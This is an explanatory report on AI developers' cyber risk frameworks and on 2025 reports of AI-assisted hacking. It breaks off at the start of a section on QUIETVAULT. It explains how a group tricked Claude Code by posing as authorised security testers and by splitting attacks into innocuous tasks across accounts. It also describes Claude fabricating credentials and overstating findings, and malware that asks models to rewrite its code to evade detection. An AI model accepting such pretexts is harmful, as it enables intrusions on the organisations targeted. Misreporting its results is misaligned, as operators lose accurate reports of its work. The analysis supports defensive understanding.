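# How 2025 reports of AI-orchestrated intrusion campaigns changed developers' cyber risk posture

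## What had AI developers committed to on cyber risk before the reports?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read and write computer code. By 2025 their developers also offered them as agentic coding tools, in which a model works on a connected computer, writing and running code and using other software over many steps. These tools can find software flaws for owners who want to fix them or for attackers who want to exploit them. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude's coding tool to run most of a cyber espionage campaign, and Google reported malware that queries language models while it runs. Over the following year the leading developers tightened their handling of cyber risk. Whether the attacks caused this depends partly on what the developers had promised, and were already doing, in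 October 2025.

A developer's cyber risk posture is everything it does about offensive misuse of its models. It has five layers:

1. Written thresholds: the levels of hacking ability at which the developer has promised extra precautions.
2. Threshold rulings: its decisions on whether a given model has reached such a level.
3. Safeguards on deployed models: training a model to refuse harmful tasks, monitoring its use, banning accounts, and running misuse classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or outputs for signs of abuse.
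4. Access rules: who may use which abilities, including trusted access, under which vetted defenders get capabilities that other users do not.
5. Public reporting: what the developer publishes about its tests, its safeguards and the attackers it catches.

A company can change these layers separately. For example, it can rewrite a threshold with no effect on users, or quickly add a classifier while its written policy stays the same.

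### Thresholds and rulings

AI developers set out their commitments in safety frameworks, the policies they publish on severe risks. The most relevant here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). All three use capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do. Once a model can do one of them, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

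Developers could have based their thresholds on computing power or risk instead of capability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which all three companies belong, sets out the trade-off. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Everyone cares about the risk itself, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to assess than risk, because developers can test for it.

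A threshold ruling is the decision about whether a particular model fits that description. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests before a release and compare the scores with cutoffs they set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. The group then sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who decide.

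At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the burden of proof is heavier. If the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently below a threshold, it acts as though the model had passed it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, for example, reports that the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than its ASL-2 baseline. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its critical levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company makes a response plan, which may consist of more testing if the model is still far from the critical level.

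In each case the company judges its own product. It may also decide, as a precaution, that a model has met a threshold without having proof that the model has the ability in question.

### Evaluations and threat-intelligence reports

Rulings rely mostly on evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can do. The usual cyber evaluation is a capture-the-flag test (CTF), in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden string. A cyber range is a larger version that imitates a whole network.

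The GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025, shows how a developer turns test scores into a judgment about risk. OpenAI gave its models 30 attempts at each cyber range scenario, in one setup with only the goal and a login key and in another with a rough plan as a hint. The main model, gpt-5-thinking, solved no scenario without the hint. A smaller variant solved one of the easier scenarios twice. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, ran its own challenges and found that gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker.

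Such numbers can overstate or understate a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testers tell the model exactly what to aim for, that cyber ranges usually have no defenders, and that the model may have seen published solutions during training, all of which can raise its score. But an attacker may also get more out of a model than its testers did, by building better software around it or being more patient. OpenAI therefore treats any one-off result as a lower bound.

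A threat-intelligence report is a different kind of evidence, because a security team writes it from its own records of real attackers, targets and defences. The team cannot rerun the attack without the model, so it cannot measure uplift, meaning how much more the attacker achieved with the model than without it. It also sees only the attackers it catches, and only what they chose to try. One well-documented campaign can show that a model is able to do something, but a year without any campaign would show much less about what the model cannot do.

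The frameworks allowed both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's rulings reflected "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind listed monitoring after release as one source of evidence and past incidents as one factor in deciding how strong safeguards must be. But neither provision required the company to issue a new ruling on a model because someone had used it in an attack.

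### The written positions

Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force from 14 May 2025 until February 2026 according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), set thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. Cyber operations was the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that "require significant investigation and may require stronger safeguards than ASL-2 provides". The company defined the capability as "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples included discovering new chains of zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". An espionage campaign run by a model fits that last example fairly well but is less clearly "destructive".

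Anthropic said it had not committed to a stricter standard because, by the time models reached such abilities, there might be evidence that one was unnecessary, for instance if defenders could use the same abilities. In the meantime, it promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and document notable results. The Frontier Model Forum includes Anthropic's definition in its table of members' cyber thresholds, but an outside review from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, more accurately lists "no formal threshold". Anthropic's cyber tests included 58 CTF challenges, three network ranges and a further 39 challenges from a public benchmark, according to the same review, but no score on any of them would have obliged the company to act.

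OpenAI had two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating a whole attack, from start to finish, on a fairly well-protected target, or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that would be useful in real attacks. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and security controls that protect the model. Before using one at large scale internally, it must have safeguards against the model acting on its own account. A model is Critical if, without human help, it could build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified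 adequate safeguards.

Both levels exist to prevent what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stealing files from a few dozen organisations would fall far short of this. But the High threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of the damage people have done with it so far, so even a modest campaign could be evidence that a model had reached that threshold.

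*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and objected to its reliance on automation, since a model might make human attackers far more capable well before it could replace them. The critique expressed fairly little concern about cyber misuse overall, predicting that small-scale misuse would happen and be noticed before any large-scale misuse, at least where the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it.

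The framework that Google DeepMind published on 22 September 2025 had a single cyber level, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reached this level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Before releasing such a model to outside users, the company had to review a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind replaced this version of the framework in April 2026, according to its list of versions.

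Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also had thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum gives their wording as of January 2026. Amazon's threshold was a model that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Microsoft used a scale from Low to Critical, on which a model reached High if it gave a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. Meta's thresholds described outcomes: the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, the automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage through scams.

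Most of these thresholds concern novice or moderately skilled attackers rather than state-sponsored intruders. The Forum observes that frameworks generally do not discuss what highly skilled, well-resourced groups might do with a model, even though such groups may be able to cause the greatest harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception because it mentions an expert attacker with ample resources.

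### Rulings, safeguards and access in October 2025

Before the reports, none of the three companies with the most at stake had ruled that a released model met a cyber threshold, and Anthropic had not set one. OpenAI made its last such decision before the reports on 15 September 2025, when it released GPT-5-Codex, a model built for agentic coding. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the model did significantly better than its predecessors on capture-the-flag (CTF) and cyber range tests, but the Safety Advisory Group found that it fell short of the High threshold. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

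Google had come closest to reaching a critical level of cyber capability. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) records a significant increase in cyber uplift over earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, gives results for a stronger version. That model solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of the 13 hard ones, which Google considered most like real attacks. Google again concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. It was using an older definition, under which a model reached that level if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The September framework replaced that test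 with one based on expected harm, which is harder for outsiders to check.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had begun adding safeguards against hacking before the reports of late 2025, although no ruling had required them. Both cited the growing ability of their models. OpenAI had trained GPT-5-Codex to refuse requests for malware, and the model passed every case in an internal set of tests. The company had also added monitoring, and it was building cyber safeguards similar to its biological ones "to prepare for future more capable models". By default the tool ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace without network access. The sandbox mainly protects users from accidents and from hostile text that the model might read, and users could loosen it, so it would not have stopped a user who was the attacker. Google DeepMind had deployed cyber mitigations by August, but its model card explains only the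 biological and chemical ones in any detail.

Anthropic's position was less clear-cut. Claude Opus 4 ran under ASL-3, but that standard's deployment safeguards target misuse of the capability that triggered it, which was biological. For hacking, Anthropic relied on its baseline safeguards, which were a usage policy, training against harmful behaviour, and automated abuse detection.

The frameworks mostly set out options for controlling access, not rules. Anthropic committed to considering "tiered access controls or phased deployments for models with advanced cyber capabilities". Its ASL-3 standard also called for criteria on when to give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, subject to vetting and logging. OpenAI listed "trust-based access" as one possible argument that a High model is safe to release, and Google DeepMind listed user verification as a possible measure. None of these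 provisions committed a company to an access programme for security professionals.

Public reporting was more developed, at least for test results. OpenAI had promised to publish evaluation results in each tracked area for major releases, with redactions where it saw a need. Anthropic hoped to publish updates on its cyber assessments about every six months, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) included cybersecurity evaluations. Google DeepMind aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. These commitments concerned models and their safeguards, while publishing what a company knew about attackers among its own users was a separate practice.

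## What did Anthropic report about the September 2025 espionage campaign, and how credible is it?

In August 2025, three months before it published the espionage case, Anthropic described a smaller campaign that also used Claude Code, its agentic coding tool. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a cybercriminal whom the company tracks as GTG-2002 had used the tool to steal data and extort money. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

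Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped during live break-ins, reworked malware when security software detected it, and sorted the stolen files. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking victims out of their systems, as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand and drafted the ransom notes. Most demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

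Security researchers call this way of working "vibe hacking". It is hard to tell how much the criminal left to the model. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. In November, it cited the case as a less autonomous precedent, in which people still directed the operation. Both accounts can be true if the criminal directed the model to each step and left it to work out how to carry that step out. Anthropic called the AI's role "unprecedented" in both reports, so the details of what the model did deserve more weight than that description.

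The criminal had falsely told Claude Code that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity, but within weeks a much better organised group was using nearly the same pretext.

### About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic published its full report on that group, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, in November 2025. A shorter announcement with the same title is dated 13 November. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and assesses "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it.

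One of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the activity in mid-September, and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days they worked out how far the campaign reached, banning accounts as they found them, warning affected organisations and bringing in the authorities. Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. He testified under oath at a congressional hearing in December that Anthropic detected the activity within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

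The group targeted roughly 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that there were as many as four, and that the attackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic told the newspaper that the group had not breached the US government, but would not comment on whether it had tried.

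Anthropic named neither the targets nor the Claude model involved, so outsiders cannot compare the campaign with that model's published test scores.

### Who did what

Before any attack began, people built a software framework to run it. The framework connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was "the hardest part of this entire system" and took a lot of human labour.

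The report divides the campaign into six phases. The first, target selection, was mostly human work. An operator entered a target, and the framework then set Claude to work, often on several targets at once.

Claude then did nearly all of the reconnaissance. It catalogued the targets' systems, studied how users logged in and looked for weaknesses, keeping the work on each target separate. In one of the successful break-ins, it mapped the victim's internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems.

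In the third phase, Claude tested for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. In Anthropic's example, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. It wrote an exploit, checked that it worked and produced a report. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to get in and explored the services inside. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

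Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tested which systems each one opened, and used them to move through the network. People reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

Anthropic saw the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. In its other worked example, which comes from this phase, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, mapped its structure, and extracted account details and scrambled passwords. It then created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours. A person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving the final choice of data to steal. In the published sequence, this review comes after Claude had created the hidden account and downloaded the results, too late to prevent either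 step.

The sixth phase was documentation and handover. Claude kept written records throughout the campaign, which let one operator take over from another or resume after an interruption. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

In the two worked examples, the person accounts for about 3 to 5 percent of the working time if low estimates are compared with low and high with high, and at most about 14 percent under any pairing. But the examples are illustrations, not averages, and Klein's interviews suggest more exchange between operators and Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that a person received Claude's list of a target's systems before any testing began, a check that does not appear in the first example. He told The Wall Street Journal that operators also questioned results, with remarks such as "that doesn't look right, Claude, are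 you sure?" In its announcement, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

The full report is also unclear about how much of the planning Claude did. One passage describes Claude as the "orchestration system" that broke attacks into tasks and gave them to other instances of Claude. The next paragraph describes it as an "execution engine" inside a larger system, whose "orchestration logic" tracked the attack, moved it from phase to phase and combined the results. If ordinary software did those jobs, people did much of the planning when they wrote it. The label "AI-orchestrated" would then overstate Claude's role, although Claude would still have chosen and carried out most of the individual steps.

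### How the group got past Claude's training

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators pretended to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. This was plausible because companies hire testers to break into their systems, and those testers run the same scanners and try to exploit the same flaws as criminals. Unlike criminals, testers have the owner's permission, but Claude had no reliable way to check for that from inside a conversation.

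The group also split up the work, so no single conversation contained the whole campaign. The framework gave Claude small technical jobs that looked routine, such as checking whether a set of credentials worked, without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group spread these jobs across many accounts, which ran separate instances of Claude against different targets, and hid its location behind a private network.

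Both tricks exploit safeguards that judge one request at a time. Monitoring can compare requests across accounts and over days, and according to the report, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually led to detection. Graham mentioned detection by classifiers and by YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams write to recognise malicious material.

Congressman Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to find a system's vulnerabilities should immediately raise a flag. Such a rule would have caught the group sooner, but it would also flag the work of every legitimate tester and many programmers checking their own code. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with the changes it made after the campaign, which began with better classifiers for cyber misuse.

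### What does "80 to 90 percent" measure?

The best-known figure from the report is that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic has described this share in several ways. In the full report, Anthropic applied it to "all tactical work" and put the human contribution at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the announcement, Anthropic applied it to the whole campaign. Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks in his written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, and to "the work that previously required humans to do" in his spoken testimony.

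The share of tactical work, the share of the whole campaign, and the share of work that previously required humans are different quantities. The whole campaign should include choosing the targets and building the framework, which tactical work leaves out. A count of all tactical work might include every network scan that Claude launched, but a count of work that previously required humans should exclude scanning, since software did that long before language models existed. Anthropic has not published the count behind the figure or explained what it treats as one unit of work, so a quick password test might count as much as writing an exploit.

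Anthropic inferred the figure from "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" in its own records. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Claude received much more data than it produced as text, which the company took as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for someone to read.

This is good evidence that nobody typed each instruction by hand. It is weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because an ordinary script can also send several requests per second, and the group had written software for that purpose. Claude's share of the work would also be lower if the records included what people did away from Claude, such as building the framework, checking results on their own machines or using the stolen access afterwards.

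On 14 November, a day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected its description of the campaign's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a note explaining the change. The full report gives the lower rate, so the mistake was probably made in summarising it and did not affect the analysis. Still, the original figure made the campaign look far more extraordinary than it was, because several requests per second, spread over dozens of targets, is fast for a person but ordinary for software.

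Even an exact percentage would describe only how the group divided the work between people and a model. It would not measure uplift, which is how much more the group achieved by using the model. A team could hand 90 percent of its tasks to a model and break into no more networks than before. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised this problem in a post quoted by CyberScoop: "We still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI".

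Graham came closer to measuring uplift in written testimony, which gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Klein had given a similar number in November. But Graham illustrated the estimate with the 80 to 90 percent figure, and ten workers out of eleven is about 90 percent, so the two figures may be the same judgement in different forms. Neither Graham nor Klein explained the method, and it is unclear whether the estimate allows for the labour of building the framework. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, uses a more demanding definition of uplift, namely how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth.

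Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's written thresholds depended on how much a model helps an attacker, and the percentage gives little information about that. OpenAI's High threshold depended partly on automation, so a real campaign in which people approved only a few steps is relevant evidence, even if a skilled team could have done everything by hand.

### The limits Anthropic admitted

According to the Anthropic report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic described these errors more mildly in its announcement, writing that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally" hallucinated credentials. Anthropic considered the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to validate all of Claude's claims carefully.

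That is hard to reconcile with the worked examples, in which a person reviews hours of work in a few minutes. Perhaps the operators checked only the claims they meant to act on, or perhaps they did much of the checking outside Claude, where Anthropic could not observe it. In the second case, humans did more of the work than the report suggests.

The company also acknowledged that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source security testing tools, including network scanners and password crackers. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic concluded from this that if the skill lies in connecting common tools, other groups can soon do the same.

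Sceptics drew the opposite conclusion. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers compared AI with Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that, in their view, never made attackers much more capable. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," said Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher. Beaumont is right, and Anthropic does not dispute his point, but old techniques become more dangerous when one operator can use them against 30 organisations at once.

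Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude, but wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". The report contains no evidence about other companies' models, so in November 2025 this was a guess. Testing it would require threat reports from other developers.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Critics most often complained that the report lacked technical evidence. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, which security companies usually include with such reports. These are traces, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can use to check their own systems for the same attackers. Beaumont wrote that, in terms of actionable intelligence, "there's nothing in the report". The Stack quoted a consultant known as Kostas T, who called it "90%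 Flex 10% Value", and an offensive security specialist called djnn, who said readers could verify very little of it. djnn also asked how an emergency response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham later testified that the recipients included other frontier AI developers. This partly answers Beaumont, since at least some defenders received the data, but not djnn, because the public still cannot verify anything. Publishing indicators was also possible. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity had published them in its report on a different hacking group that it believed was using language models, and Anthropic itself included an indicators section when it described a Russian espionage campaign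 in September 2026.

The attribution to China drew a similar objection. SC Media pointed out that the November report did not explain how Anthropic had reached its "high confidence", but said this did not make the attribution wrong. A Chinese embassy spokesman in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. China's foreign ministry accused Anthropic of making the allegation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

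Anthropic later gave some of its reasons for linking the campaign to the Chinese state. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they kept Chinese lunch breaks, and that the network they used to hide their location provided technical evidence. Klein said the company had more evidence that it could not reveal.

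Working hours are weak evidence because they fit anyone with an office job in the right time zone, and a careful impostor could imitate them. The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but only Anthropic and its partners have seen it. Readers therefore have to take the step from "probably Chinese" to "state-sponsored" largely on trust. In September 2026 Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than its original wording. However, it used the same phrase for other groups in that report, so it may not have meant to revise its view.

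Some critics also wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model. The Stack quoted the Grugq, a well-known pseudonymous security researcher, who asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic's model if the country was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a state-sponsored group to build something in-house, where no American company could watch it. Saade suspected that the hackers wanted publicity to send a message to Washington.

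Graham's simpler explanation was that the group probably picked Claude because it was good at coding and long tasks. That seems more likely than Saade's theory, because a group that wanted attention would have had little reason to spread its work over many accounts and hide behind a private network.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Stack reported that LeCun was replying to US senator Chris Murphy and told him that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, dismissed Anthropic's report as marketing, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

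Anthropic did have something to gain. It ends its report by arguing that defenders need AI, which it sells. Graham used the case before Congress to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy the company already supported. But LeCun specifically accused Anthropic of seeking restrictions on open-source models, which it does not ask for in the November report, and LeCun's own employer had released many of its models openly. Publishing also had a downside for Anthropic, which had to admit that spies had used its product to break into companies and government agencies, and that its safeguards had taken up to two weeks to detect them.

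The Stack also recalled a 2024 claim by Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. This is a more useful warning than speculation about motives, because someone at Anthropic had believed a model's false report of success. The investigators in 2025 knew about this problem and reported it, but they also used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign data, and the report does not describe how they checked its analysis.

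The low success rate also raised doubts. SC Media estimated that a handful of break-ins among 30 targets meant a rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent, and the Journal's upper figure of four break-ins gives 13 percent. Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether hackers working by hand would have done better. Anthropic has not answered this directly. Graham acknowledged that most attempts failed and told Congress that the lesson was not about "what the attack was able to accomplish".

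The success rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic cut the campaign short, and it counted only the intrusions it could confirm. Nobody has published a rate for comparable attacks by human teams. A group that spends only a few minutes of human attention on each step may be content with four successful intrusions, particularly when the victims include a government agency or a large technology company.

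Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. "Why do the models give these attackers what they want 90% of the time," he asked Ars Technica. Tentler misreads the figure, which is the share of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. Claude could do 90 percent of the tasks and still get many of them wrong, as the report indicates it did.

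Outside evidence also suggested that the method could work. CyberScoop noted that earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack using a publicly available version of ChatGPT in a similar framework. By September 2026, Anthropic could point to public software with much of the same functionality. Tentler's doubt that such automation was possible has not held up, but this does not prove that Anthropic described this campaign accurately.

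### Has anyone else confirmed the campaign?

There appears to be no independent published evidence of the campaign from victims, governments, security firms that investigated the break-ins, or other AI developers that received the indicators. This is not very suspicious in itself, since organisations that discover spies in their networks often keep quiet about it. But it means nearly everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic.

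Official documents can give a different impression. In a letter of 26 November asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) attributed its description of the campaign to "Anthropic's November 2025 report". At the hearing, Magaziner said that China had launched an AI-powered attack "against our country", a stronger claim than Anthropic had made. Graham's written testimony described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Royal Hansen, a Google vice president who testified alongside Graham, referred to "the attack described by Anthropic" and offered no evidence from Google's own records.

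Graham's sworn testimony makes Anthropic's account somewhat more credible, because a witness who knowingly misleads Congress risks prosecution. It would therefore be surprising if Anthropic had made up the campaign or seriously misrepresented the main events. The testimony gives less support to the 80 to 90 percent and ten-person team figures, which Graham presented as estimates.

Volexity's work provides some indirect support for Anthropic's account. In October 2025, Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388 had used language models in its operations. It based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some "nonsensical decisions" that a person would have been unlikely to make. Its president, Steven Adair, told The Wall Street Journal that China-backed hackers had used the models to choose targets, write deceptive emails and create malware. This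 is independent evidence that such hackers were using language models in 2025, but it is not evidence about GTG-1002 or about a model running most of a break-in.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, also lists the campaign as C0062 in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which many security teams use. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, sorts the reported actions into 26 techniques and sub-techniques, from scanning networks to creating a hidden account. Anthropic's report lacked such a classification, which was one of djnn's complaints. The entry partly fills that gap and shows that the report was specific enough to classify.

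But MITRE's entry gives the same single reference for every technique, and its details closely follow Anthropic's report, including the server flaw and the database from the worked examples. Nothing in the entry suggests that MITRE examined a victim's network or Anthropic's records. It attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor, a weaker claim than state sponsorship. It goes further than Anthropic in describing the theft of data "over Claude", which suggests that the stolen files left the victims' networks through the model. Anthropic wrote only that Claude downloaded the results to a "local system".

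## What did malware that calls a language model do?

On 5 November 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced the espionage campaign, Google's security researchers reported finding malware that contacts a language model while running and acts on the reply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with AI capabilities that Google considered novel.

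In an AI-orchestrated intrusion such as that campaign, the model chooses and carries out most of the steps. Malware that calls a model, by contrast, is mostly ordinary software. Its author writes the requests in advance and stores them in the program, usually with an API key, a string of characters that identifies a customer to the model's provider. At a set point, the program sends a request, receives commands or code, and runs them. No person needs to supervise this, but the model makes far fewer decisions than it does in an AI-orchestrated intrusion.

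The method appeals to attackers because it may help malware evade antivirus software, which can search files for harmful instructions it recognises. Conventional malware carries those instructions with it, but malware that gets them from a model does not contain them beforehand, and they may differ each time.

Google wrote that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It had seen three of the five families in real operations, and two of those, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, used a model while running. The third, FRUITSHELL, does not appear to call a model. It is a publicly available program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and it contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools that examine it.

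### PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails sent to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails came from a compromised account and appeared to be from a ministry official. The attachment contained a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, lists both names for the same malware.

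The program collected details of the computer's hardware, running processes and network connections. It then searched three common folders for Office, text and PDF files and sent the files to the attackers, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) by Ukraine's communications security agency, SSSCIP.

Google found that the malware obtained the commands for both jobs from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access tokens to query a copy on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models. It posed as an image generator and showed the victim questions about making a picture while it queried Qwen in the background. It then ran the commands Qwen returned without checking them.

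Qwen added little to this attack. The attackers had already decided what to collect and where to look. The model only wrote the commands for listing a computer's hardware and copying its documents, which malware authors have long written themselves. Keeping the commands out of the file may have given the attackers some protection from antivirus software, but neither Google nor SSSCIP measured that or reported the number of victims.

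CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA gave no reasons for the link. Google attributed the attack to APT28 without qualification. It said it had discovered the malware in June, and that this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. Newer samples had better-disguised code and a different way of communicating with the attackers, so the group was evidently still developing the malware.

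### PROMPTFLUX and Gemini

In early June 2025, Google discovered PROMPTFLUX, a dropper (a program that installs other software). It hides behind a fake installer and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

PROMPTFLUX carries an API key for Google's Gemini. One version regularly requests new code for evading antivirus software. Another prompts Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour, keeping the key and the rewriting instructions so that each new copy can do the same. If this worked, security software that recognised one copy might miss the next.

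PROMPTFLUX probably did not work yet. Google concluded that it was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network. In the version that requested evasion code from Gemini, the developer had disabled the function that would have updated the program, though the malware saved Gemini's replies to a log file. It also limited its calls to Gemini. Google did not name a group behind the malware, but the file names resembled those that profit-seeking criminals use. Google disabled the associated accounts and other assets, and said it had used the case to strengthen Gemini's safeguards.

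### QUIETVAULT and the victim's own AI tools

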